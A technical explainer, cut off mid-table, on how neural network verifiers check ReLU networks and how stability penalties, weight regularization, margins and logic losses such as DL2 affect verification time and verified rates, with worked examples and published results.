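# Training neural networks to be easier to verify: ReLU stability, sparsity and weight regularization, and what they mean for logic losses

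## How a verifier checks a ReLU network, and what a logic loss adds to training

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a trained network obeys a stated property on every input in some region, or to find an input that breaks the property. Testing cannot prove the property, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and each test checks only one. Much of the interest in verification comes from safety-critical uses. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS Xu as the oldest benchmark in the field. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near.

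Proofs of this kind can be very slow, because in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. People who run verifiers therefore set a time limit, and some checks reach it without an answer. The number of checks that time out depends on the network as well as the verifier, so training can change it. Some training methods add a penalty to keep neurons from switching between on and off inside the region. Others set many of the weights to zero or keep them small. Both approaches can shorten proofs without changing the verifier.

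In a separate line of work, researchers train networks with logic losses, which turn a written property into a number that training can reduce. Some papers on logic losses report how many cases a verifier could prove after training. This count is hard to interpret because it depends on both how often the property holds and how hard the network is to check.

### Networks, properties and outcomes

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies an activation function to the results. In a ReLU network this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The last layer usually has no ReLU. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes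 the ReLU as a function that turns on or off depending on its input. A neuron is off when it outputs 0 and on when it passes its input through. If every neuron's state is known, the whole network reduces to a single linear function plus a constant, which is easy to analyse, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing the states.

A property of a network f requires the output f(x) to meet a condition for every input x in a region. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. The ACAS Xu networks, for instance, take five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and choose among five advisories. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that one of their properties is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. For image classifiers, the property is usually local robustness. The region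 is a small box around one image, in which each pixel may change by at most some ε, and the condition is that the predicted class stays the same. Each test image gives a separate check, so papers report percentages.

A verifier proves the property (verified), produces a counterexample (violated), or stops with neither (undecided). *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) writes these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0. A complete verifier never returns 0 given enough time, but with a time limit it returns 0 on hard cases.

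The verified rate, also called provable accuracy or verified constraint satisfaction, is the share of checks that end in a proof within the time limit. The true satisfaction rate is the share of checks on which the property holds, whether or not the verifier proves it in time. It can be observed directly only when every check is decided.

### From bounds to branches

Interval arithmetic is the tool that needs the least computation. The region gives a range for every input. To find the smallest value a weighted sum can take, the verifier sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum smallest, and it finds the largest value in the same way. This gives the neuron's pre-activation bounds, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the number z that enters each ReLU. After the ReLU, the range becomes max(0, l) to max(0, u), and the verifier uses these ranges as inputs to the next layer.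 The true values never fall outside the bounds, but the bounds are often far too wide. This is because the method assumes that all the terms in a sum can take their worst values at once, even when they depend on the same x and cannot.

A neuron is stable if its lower bound l is at least zero, so that it is always on in the region, or if its upper bound u is at most zero, so that it is always off. If l is below zero and u is above zero, the neuron is unstable. A stable neuron is linear throughout the region and adds almost no work for the verifier.

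For unstable neurons, most verifiers use a relaxation, which is a looser description of the network. Li, Song and Li (2026) describe the usual one in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. The ReLU lies between an upper line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and a lower line αz through the origin, whose slope α the verifier can choose between 0 and 1. With lines in place of ReLUs, the verifier can quickly compute a lower bound on the margin, which is how far the network's worst output lies on the safe side of the property's limit. If that bound is positive, the property holds.

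If the bound is not positive, the relaxed network breaks the property at some point, and the verifier runs the real network there. If the real network also breaks the property, the check ends. Otherwise it was a false alarm. False alarms occur because the relaxation allows any output between the lines, including values the ReLU would not give. For example, a neuron with bounds −4 and 4 has its upper line at height 2 when z = 0, where the ReLU gives 0.

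After a false alarm, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with z at least zero and one with z below zero. The neuron is linear in each case, so its error disappears, and the extra constraint may narrow the bounds of other neurons too. The verifier then bounds both cases and splits again wherever it still has no answer.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, work through an example on a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1. The property to check is that the network's output plus 2.5 is never negative. The relaxation of the whole problem gives a bound of −2.1, which is a false alarm. Splitting one neuron gives two cases, both also false alarms, and splitting each of those gives four. Two of the four are verified with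 a bound of 0.4, one is a false alarm at −0.3, and the last, at −1.4, contains a real counterexample. The run ends with the result "violated" after seven rounds of bounding.

The search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but a proof requires closing every branch, so having many neurons to split slows verification most when the property is true. Swisa and Katz (2025) note in *Learning to Split* that N ReLUs allow up to 2^N on/off combinations and that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Verifiers rarely visit all the combinations, because bounds close many branches early and show that some neurons are stable.

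The order of splits also matters. Swisa and Katz give a two-neuron network with output −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and ask whether the output can be −0.5 or lower. If the verifier first splits on the neuron with input 2x₁, x₁ is at most 0 in the "off" case. The other neuron is then off too, so the output is 0 and the verifier can rule out that case. If it first splits on the other neuron, it can't rule out either case, because both contain inputs that take the output below −0.5.

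### Two small networks

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show why two networks with the same margin can differ in cost. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

The property is y ≥ 0.5. The two neurons are A, with input x + 0.5, and B, with input 0.5 − x. The smallest value of y is 1, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 for both neurons, so both are unstable. Each ReLU then outputs something between 0 and 1.5, and the verifier learns only that y ≥ 0, which does not prove the property. So it splits on A. If A is off, x is below −0.5, B's input is above 1, B must be on, and the case closes. If A is on, x lies between −0.5 and 1, B is still unstable, and intervals still give y ≥ 0. A split on B finishes the proof, since with both states fixed y is a linear function of x and the verifier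 can minimise it exactly. Three cases remain to prove:

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Inputs | Output y | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | −1 ≤ x < −0.5 | 0.5 − x | above 1 |
| on | on | −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 1 | exactly 1 |
| on | off | 0.5 < x ≤ 1 | x + 0.5 | above 1 |

The fourth combination, with both neurons off, would need x to be below −0.5 and above 0.5 at once.

Some verifiers can prove this without splitting into three cases. If the lower line has slope 1 for both neurons, the relaxation gives y ≥ (x + 0.5) + (0.5 − x) = 1, and the proof needs no split. If the slope is 0, it gives only y ≥ 0, which is no better than the interval bound. How much work a proof takes therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

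Now compare

y = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(2 − x) − 3

on the same inputs and with the same property. Both neurons have bounds of 1 and 3, so both are always on. The verifier can replace each ReLU by its input, the x terms cancel, and y = 4 − 3 = 1. (Adding up the neurons' separate ranges would give only y ≥ −1, so the verifier does have to use the fact that the neurons are linear.) There is nothing to split, and the margin is again 0.5.

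An interval-based verifier given no time for splitting would return "undecided" for the network with unstable neurons and "verified" for the one with stable neurons, although the property holds for both. But the stable network computes a simpler function, which outputs 1 for every input, whereas the unstable network's function bends twice and rises to 1.5 at the ends. A network whose neurons never switch inside a region can compute only a linear function there, and this will reduce accuracy on some tasks.

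### The leading verifiers in 2026

Verifier developers compare their tools at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. Tools earned ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing for a timeout. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. Over the 24 benchmarks of the regular track, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0, followed by Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a newcomer, in two months with an AI coding tool.

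The best tools propagate linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor (GPU) and use them within branch and bound. Comparing α,β-CROWN with an entrant called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much branching helps. SuperSimple runs an attack, tries two kinds of linear bounds, and then stops without branching. It proved 544 cases on the regular track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Branching is not the only difference between them, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and α,β-CROWN has other refinements. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples, where SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182.

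Marabou, an older verifier, was not among the entrants, but Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) used it for the logic loss experiments in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. They chose it because it accepts a wider class of properties than some other tools, and they limited each check to 30 seconds. A faster verifier or a longer limit would probably have left fewer cases undecided.

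### What a logic loss adds

Ordinary training reduces a prediction loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the data. Nothing in it refers to a property over a region. A logic loss supplies that missing term. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, gave one of the earliest general recipes, with rules that fit in a few lines:

- The comparison a ≤ b costs max(a − b, 0), so it costs nothing when it holds and otherwise costs the size of the violation.
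- "And" adds the costs of its two parts.
- "Or" multiplies them, so the cost is zero as soon as one part holds.

DL2 handles "not" by first rewriting the formula, so that "not a ≤ b" becomes b < a. Fischer and colleagues prove that the total loss is zero exactly when the property holds at the given point.

Suppose the unstable two-neuron network from earlier must satisfy 0.5 ≤ y and y ≤ 1.2. At x = 0 the output is 1 and the loss is zero. At x = 1 the output is 1.5, which meets the lower limit but exceeds the upper limit by 0.3, so the total loss is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. A training step would then adjust the weights to lower y at x = 1.

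A property covers every point in its region, and training cannot add up infinitely many costs. Fischer and colleagues therefore look for a bad point with an attack, projected gradient descent. The attack starts somewhere in the region, takes steps in the direction that makes the violation worse, and moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the region. The training step then reduces the loss at the point the attack found. Flinkow and colleagues write the full objective in roughly this form:

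$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\hat y)}\Big[\, L_{\text{pred}}\big(\hat y, f_\theta(\hat x)\big) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} L_{\text{logic}}\big(\hat y, f_\theta(x)\big) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x̂ and ŷ for a training input and its correct answer, and B for the box of radius ε around x̂. The coefficient λ sets how much the property counts relative to prediction. Flinkow and colleagues choose it so that both terms change the weights by comparable amounts. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from boxes around training examples to boxes with any fixed limits, such as a range of sensor readings, which suits controllers like ACAS Xu.

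The attack may not find the true maximum in this objective, so the loss can reach zero while counterexamples remain. The logic term depends on the network's outputs at single points, and does not include pre-activation bounds, the number of unstable neurons or any measure of a verifier's work. DL2 does not reward a wider margin once the property holds at the point found, though some other logics do. Training with a logic loss may therefore make a network easier or harder to verify, but only as a side effect.

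### Two ways for a verified rate to rise

Suppose the property truly holds on a share S of the checks, and the verifier proves a share p of those true cases within the time limit. The verified rate is then

V = S × p.

A verified rate of 40% could mean that the property holds on 50% of the checks and the verifier proves 80% of those, or that it holds on 80% and the verifier proves 50% of those. The property holds in every verified case and fails in every violated one, so the share of checks on which it holds, S, lies between V and V + U, where U is the undecided share.

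Timeouts can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. The 2026 competition included image classifiers from certified training, a family of methods that aims at provable robustness. The competition report gives α,β-CROWN's results on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. On CIFAR-10, at the smaller of two perturbation sizes, the verifier proved robustness on 66.04% of images for a standard-width network and 60.28% for a wider one. Another 6.58% of the checks timed out for the standard network and 14.33% for the wider one. The true satisfaction rate is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network may well be more robust.

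The share of checks on which an attack fails is another estimate of S, one that is never too low but can be much too high. Flinkow and colleagues trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, to satisfy the property that no item of clothing scores higher as footwear than as its own class, and no footwear scores higher as clothing. On the classifier trained with DL2, their attack failed on 99.8% of test images. On a sample of those images, Marabou verified 31.0% and left 36.6% undecided, so it found counterexamples on the remaining third or so.

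Networks trained without any logic loss had a verified rate of 19.0% on the same property, with 1.8% undecided. These figures are averages over five training runs, and the DL2 runs varied a great deal. Taken at face value, they mean that S was at most 20.8% without the logic loss and at least 31.0% with DL2, so the property did hold more often with DL2. The verifier proved at least nine tenths of the true cases in time without the logic loss, but with DL2 that share could be anything from under a half to all of them. DL2 may have made these networks harder to verify, in which case the verified rate understates what the training achieved. A different logic loss could instead make networks easier to verify, and part of a high verified rate would then come from that.

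## Why stable neurons, narrow bounds and sparse weights shorten proofs

A verifier splits neurons only when its bounds are too loose to prove the property. A network can therefore be quick to check because it has few unstable neurons to split, or because its bounds are tight enough to make most splits unnecessary. Stability penalties mainly reduce the number of unstable neurons, while small and sparse weights mainly tighten the bounds. Tighter bounds also let the verifier prove that more neurons are stable.

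### Counting the cases

A network with U unstable neurons in a region has at most 2^U on/off patterns to consider. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that this worst case halves with each neuron that becomes stable, so ten fewer unstable neurons divide it by 1,024.

The same count appears when a verifier hands the problem to a general-purpose solver as a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an unstable neuron with input z and output h by four inequalities and a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

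$$h \ge z, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

If a = 0, the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≤ ua force h to be 0. If a = 1, the inequalities h ≥ z and h ≤ z − l(1 − a) force h to equal z. A stable neuron doesn't need the binary variable a, so the program has one binary variable for each unstable neuron, and the solver branches on these variables.

The total number of neurons matters much less than the number of unstable ones. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. Tjeng and colleagues compared two classifiers of handwritten digits with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The one from certified training averaged 121 unstable neurons per image and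 took 3.5 seconds to check. The one from adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs, averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

These figures also show that 2^U is a poor predictor of verification time. An extra 425 unstable neurons would multiply the worst case by more than 10^100, but the actual time rose only by a factor of 39, because the search skips most patterns.

Two networks with the same U can have very different search times. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, trained small networks to imitate mathematical functions, then had a solver find each network's lowest output over a box, which takes the same kind of search as a proof. For one function, networks with three hidden layers of 25 neurons averaged 74.9 unstable neurons out of 75 after ordinary training, and the solver explored 462,620 cases. Adding a penalty on the looseness of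 the relaxation left the average at 74.9 but cut the cases explored to 568.

The number of unstable neurons still mattered in deeper networks. With five hidden layers and a different function, the looseness penalty alone left all 125 neurons unstable, and the solver explored 693,029 cases. When Tsay also penalised wide bounds, 77 neurons were unstable and the solver explored 204 cases.

U also depends on the verifier, since loose bounds can make a neuron that never switches count as unstable.

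### The error from one unstable neuron

If the solver lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower edges match the ReLU exactly, so all the error comes from the upper edge, the line h = u(z − l)/(u − l).

When z is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gap is simply the height of the line, which rises with z. When z is positive, the gap is

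$$\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l} - z = \frac{-l\,(u-z)}{u-l},$$

which falls as z grows. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

$$g = \frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

Both neurons in the earlier two-neuron network have bounds l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so g is 0.75/2 = 0.375. Narrowing the bounds tenfold, to −0.05 and 0.15, reduces g to 0.0375. Shifting them to −0.1 and 1.9 keeps the original width but puts the interval almost entirely on one side of zero, which reduces g to 0.095. For a fixed width, the error g is largest when the bounds are centred on zero, where it is a quarter of the width.

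*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) explains that the triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU between the bounds l and u. A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately therefore cannot get a tighter relaxation from the same bounds. Verifiers can tighten it by relaxing several neurons jointly, which takes more computation, or by splitting the problem into cases. Training can also help by changing l and u.

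*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) treats the number of unstable neurons as a good indicator of looseness, because relaxations are much looser for unstable neurons than for stable ones. But an unstable neuron doesn't always make the final bound worse. A verifier could prove the two-neuron network's property without a split because both neurons have positive output weights, so the lowest output depends only on the lower edges of the triangles. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) constructs another case where the relaxed problem has an exact solution even though some neurons are unstable.

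### How widths grow from layer to layer

Interval arithmetic gives a simple rule for the width u − l. If an input to a neuron can vary over a range of width d, a weight w turns that into a range of width |w|d. The widths add up, and the constant term has no effect because it shifts both ends equally. Tsay writes the rule for neuron j, with inputs k from the previous layer, as

$$\Delta_j = \sum_k |w_{jk}|\,\Delta^{\text{post}}_k,$$

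where Δ with the label "post" is the width after the previous layer's ReLU. A ReLU never makes a range wider, and it reduces the width to zero if the neuron is always off.

The widths can therefore multiply from layer to layer. Suppose that every input has a range of width 0.2, the absolute weights into each neuron sum to 2, and every neuron is always on. The widths are then 0.4 in the first layer, 0.8 in the second and 6.4 in the fifth. If the absolute weights sum to 1 instead, the width stays at 0.2 in every layer.

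A layer multiplies the widths of its input bounds by the absolute values of its weights, so penalties on weights tighten the bounds. An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of these absolute values to the training loss. An L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights. It also favours small weights, but rarely makes them exactly zero because its gradient for a weight w has size 2λ|w|, which shrinks as w approaches zero. The L1 gradient has size λ for every nonzero weight, however small. Pruning can then set the remaining weights whose size is below some threshold to zero.

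Consider a neuron with five inputs that each range from 0.7 to 1.3. Its weights are 0.5, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, and its constant is −0.2. At the centre of the region, where every input is 1, the four small weights cancel and the pre-activation is 0.3. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation:

| Neuron | Sum of absolute weights | Width | Bounds | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five weights | 1.3 | 0.78 | −0.09 to 0.69 | unstable |
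| Four small weights set to zero | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 | stable, always on |
| All weights and the constant halved | 0.65 | 0.39 | −0.045 to 0.345 | unstable |

Removing the four weights leaves the value at the centre unchanged and makes the neuron stable. Halving everything narrows the bounds but cannot stabilise the neuron, because l and u shrink together and keep their signs. Smaller weights stabilise a neuron only if the gap between l and u shrinks faster than the centre value's distance from zero. An L1 penalty is likely to do this when many weights contribute little to the prediction, because shrinking those weights barely raises the prediction loss. An L2 penalty penalises the largest weight most, and in this example that is the useful one.

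Sparse weights also make each case faster to process, even if the number of cases stays the same. Xiao and colleagues point out that many exact verifiers solve linear programs, and that sparse weight matrices leave fewer variables in the constraints. Weights that are small but nonzero do not help in this way.

One weakness of L1 and L2 is that they ignore where a weight sits in the network. By the width rule, a weight matters more if its input varies widely or later layers amplify its neuron's output. A weight on an input that is constant in the region adds nothing to the width, yet L1 penalizes it at the same rate as any other weight.

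### Penalties computed from the bounds

A stability penalty can target l and u directly, because interval arithmetic consists of sums and maxima and training software can compute gradients through it. Computing the bounds takes about one extra pass through the network at each training step. They are looser than a good verifier's bounds, so the penalty also applies to some neurons that the verifier would prove stable. In the third layer of their digit classifiers, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overcounted unstable neurons by up to 128.5%. A refined version, which cancels terms that pass through always-on neurons, reduced the overcount to less than 36.8%.

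**RS loss.** Xiao and colleagues wanted to reward bounds with the same sign, but the product of the two signs is flat almost everywhere and gives no useful gradient. Their ReLU stability loss, or RS loss, replaces it with a smooth function and adds this term for each neuron:

$$-\tanh(1+ul)$$

It is close to 1 for a very unstable neuron and close to −1 for one whose bounds lie far on one side of zero. Its derivatives are

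$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u} = -l\,\operatorname{sech}^2(1+ul), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial l} = -u\,\operatorname{sech}^2(1+ul).$$

For an unstable neuron, a training step lowers u and raises l, and the gradient is larger for whichever bound is closer to zero. But once ul is far below −1, the factor sech² quickly falls towards zero, and so does the gradient.

**Distance to stability.** Tsay's penalty instead averages over all hidden neurons, counting min(−l, u) for each unstable neuron and 0 for each stable one. Each gradient step moves the bound closer to zero further toward it, by raising l or lowering u. Before averaging, the gradient with respect to that bound has magnitude 1, however far the bound is from zero. The penalty also tracks the relaxation error closely, because g always lies between half of min(−l, u) and min(−l, u) itself.

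For neurons with bounds centred on zero, the two penalties compare as follows:

| Bounds l and u | Largest relaxation error g | RS loss: pull on each bound | Distance penalty: total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.298 | 1 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 and 2 | 1 | 0.020 | 1 |
| −3 and 3 | 1.5 | 0.000001 | 1 |

The RS loss has a gradient about 15 times larger for a neuron with bounds of ±0.5 than for one with bounds of ±2. At ±3 the gradient is effectively zero. This probably explains part of why published results on the RS loss disagree. Xiao and colleagues used small boxes around images, which keep many bounds close together, and their verifier ran several times faster on networks trained with the RS loss. Tsay computed bounds over a function's whole domain, where they are much wider, and found the RS loss far less effective than the distance penalty. Tsay suggested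 the RS loss's weaker gradient as the reason.

The RS loss keeps moving a neuron's bounds further from zero when the neuron has just become stable, whereas the distance penalty stops as soon as a bound reaches zero. This gives the RS loss one advantage, because a neuron that is barely stable around a training image may well be unstable around a test image.

**Mean bound width.** Another of Tsay's penalties is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons. Minimizing it pushes every upper bound down and every lower bound up with equal strength, whether or not the neuron is stable. A neuron with bounds of 5 and 9 contributes 4 although it needs no split, while an unstable neuron with bounds of −0.1 and 0.1 contributes only 0.2. By the width rule, the derivative of a neuron's width with respect to the weight w_jk is the sign of that weight times the width of its input. The penalty therefore works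 like an L1 penalty that shrinks weights more strongly when their inputs have wider bounds, and it also accounts for the effect on later layers.

**Relaxation gap.** The looseness penalty mentioned earlier measures the relaxation's error at the output. At each training input x, Tsay solves the relaxed problem, with each a free to lie between 0 and 1, to find the lowest output V(x) that the relaxation allows. The penalty is the average of f(x) − V(x), where f(x) is the true output. The solver also returns a dual variable for each constraint, which is the rate at which V would change if the constraint moved, and these variables supply the gradient. The calculation treats l and u as fixed, so it misses any gain from narrower bounds, but adding the width penalty approximately restores this part. The method makes training roughly five to ten times slower, and a small gap at the training points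 does not guarantee a small gap over the whole region.

**Neuron behavior consistency.** *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares the pre-activations at a training input x with those at a neighbour x′ in the same box, instead of computing bounds. A neuron is consistent if its pre-activation has the same sign at both points. An attack chooses x′ by taking gradient steps that reduce consistency. Sign agreement has no useful gradient, so the loss uses the cosine similarity between each layer's pre-activations at the two points, with more weight on layers that have fewer neurons. Another term keeps the output probabilities at x and x′ close together.

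This avoids the looseness of interval arithmetic but is less closely tied to what a verifier computes. A neuron's pre-activation may have the same sign at x and x′ but change sign elsewhere in the box. Cosine similarity can also miss a switch between x and x′. If a layer's two pre-activations are 3 and 0.1 at x, and 3 and −0.1 at x′, the second neuron has switched, but the similarity is 0.998.

A network can also have a low bound-based penalty and still be hard to verify. Suppose training divides a neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and multiplies its outgoing weights by 10. The network computes the same function, the neuron is just as unstable, and the same error reaches the output, but the neuron's contributions to the distance and width penalties fall by a factor of ten. The RS loss has the same weakness, since shrinking l and u towards zero lowers it from nearly 1 to −0.76 without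 stabilising the neuron. An L1 or L2 penalty on all layers discourages such rescaling because the outgoing weights grow. Cosine similarity does not reward a layer for rescaling all its neurons by the same factor.

### Adversarial training as an L1 penalty

Some of this pressure on the weights may be present even without an explicit penalty. Take a linear model f(x) = w·x + b and an attack that can change each input by up to ε. The worst attack moves every input by ε in the harmful direction and changes the output by

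$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots) = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1,$$

which is half the width that interval arithmetic gives. Training on the worst-case input therefore favours a small L1 norm. Xiao and colleagues use this argument to explain why adversarially trained networks often have many sparse layers.

For linear regression, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the exact form of the adversarial loss, with coefficients β in place of w:

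$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i - x_i^\top\beta| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_1\big)^2$$

On records of 442 diabetes patients, this loss gave almost the same coefficients as the Lasso, the standard regression method with an L1 penalty, and many were zero. If the limit on the attack applies to the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each input, the result resembles an L2 penalty.

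The equivalence has limits even for linear models. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when there are more coefficients than data points, the solution with the smallest L1 norm among those that fit the data perfectly is optimal for every ε below a threshold. Increasing ε within that range need not make the coefficients smaller. Above another threshold, setting all coefficients to zero is optimal.

Classification adds another difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show that for logistic regression, with the correct class written as t = 1 or −1, the adversarial loss is

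$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - t\,f(x))\big).$$

Because the L1 term is inside the loss, its effect fades once the model classifies an example with a large margin, whereas the effect of an ordinary L1 penalty does not. If the expression inside exp is −5, for example, the gradient with respect to the L1 norm is less than 1% of its maximum.

The argument is only suggestive for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an L1 penalty overestimates the damage an attack can do to a network with several hidden layers. Their digit classifier trained well against attacks with ε = 0.25, but even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the training error above 5%. Xiao and colleagues also had to add an L1 penalty and pruning because adversarial training alone did not make their networks easy to verify.

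The same calculation applies to a logic loss that uses an attack. Suppose a linear model must satisfy f(x) ≤ c throughout the box. At the worst point, the DL2 loss of Fischer and colleagues is

$$\max\big(f(\hat x) + \varepsilon\|w\|_1 - c,\; 0\big),$$

where x̂ is the centre of the box. Training reduces the L1 norm with strength ε until the property holds, and then the pull stops. A logic loss could thus make weights smaller as a side effect, mostly in networks that start far from satisfying the property.

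### Margin as a separate route to an easy proof

A proof can also be quick when many neurons are unstable, provided that the property holds by more than the relaxation error. For a network with one hidden layer, the comparison is easy to write down. Let m be the true margin, let v_j be the weight from neuron j to the output, and suppose that the output must stay above some limit. The triangle can overstate a neuron's output by at most g_j and never understates it. Overstating it lowers the network's output only if v_j is negative, so

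$$\text{relaxed margin} \;\ge\; m - \sum_{j:\,v_j<0} |v_j|\,g_j.$$

Twenty unstable neurons with bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 and outgoing weights of −0.1 allow up to 1,048,576 on/off patterns. But their total error is at most 20 × 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.75, so the verifier can prove any property that holds by more than 0.75 without splitting. If the margin is 0.2, it may have to split. In deeper networks, errors from early layers also widen the bounds of later ones, so the total error is no longer a simple sum, but a larger margin still leaves more room for error.

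*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) reports this effect in experiments that varied one feature at a time, starting from a network with four layers of 25 hidden neurons. Properties with a large margin were easy to prove and those with a small margin were much harder, with a similar trend for all the verifiers compared. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) isolates the margin with artificial networks called TwinStream. Each contains two identical copies of a smaller network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's, and adds a chosen constant m, so its output is always m. The property to prove is that this output is positive. Changing m changes the margin without changing any hidden neuron's bounds. Interval arithmetic bounds the two copies separately, so it does not account for their cancellation. If it gives each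 copy's output a range of width r, it can prove only that the total is at least m − r, which proves the property immediately if m is larger than r.

Margins may also help explain why networks with similar numbers of unstable neurons can take very different times to verify. Tjeng and colleagues counted how many of the nine wrong digits their verifier could rule out from bounds alone, before any search. For a large network with 312 unstable neurons, it ruled out 6.9 on average and took 46 seconds per image. For a much smaller network with 298 unstable neurons, it ruled out none and took 312 seconds.

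The difficulty of a proof depends on the margin relative to the relaxation error. Doubling every weight and constant in the last layer doubles the margin of a robustness property but also doubles the error, so the proof is no easier. A logic loss that keeps rewarding a wider margin after the property holds may therefore shorten proofs without stabilising any neurons, but only if the margin grows faster than the error.

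## Training experiments with penalties on unstable neurons

Penalties on unstable neurons shorten proofs, often several times over. Their effect on the property itself is harder to tell, because the penalty changes the weights. The verifier then checks a different network, which may be less accurate and may satisfy the property more or less often than before. Interpreting these experiments therefore requires the verified rate, the verification time, the accuracy on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy) and the accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under an attack meant to change its answer.

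### Adding the RS loss and nothing else

Xiao and colleagues trained two image classifiers for each setting. The control network used adversarial training, an L1 penalty, pruning of small weights, and a step that removes ReLUs that are almost always on or almost always off over the training images. The other network, "+RS", added the RS loss. Any difference between the two comes from the RS loss or from chance, but one network of each kind per setting is not enough to measure the effect of chance.

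The images came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Tjeng and colleagues' exact mixed-integer verifier had up to 120 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. The last column of the table below gives a range from the verified rate to the lowest available upper bound, which comes from either the attack or the verifier's counterexamples.

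| Images and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Unstable neurons | Mean solve time | Range for the true satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | control | 98.94% | 278 | 6.43 s | 91.58–94.45% |
| | +RS | 98.68% | 101 | 0.49 s | 94.33–94.38% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | control | 98.40% | 198 | 9.41 s | 86.45–90.71% |
| | +RS | 98.10% | 108 | 1.13 s | 89.79–89.98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | control | 97.75% | 161 | 11.80 s | 77.99–83.83% |
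| | +RS | 97.33% | 102 | 2.78 s | 80.68–81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | control | 64.64% | 360 | 21.75 s | 45.53–50.23% |
| | +RS | 61.12% | 234 | 13.50 s | 45.93–47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | control | 50.69% | 666 | 82.91 s | 7.09–31.28% |
| | +RS | 40.45% | 54 | 22.33 s | 20.27–22.74% |

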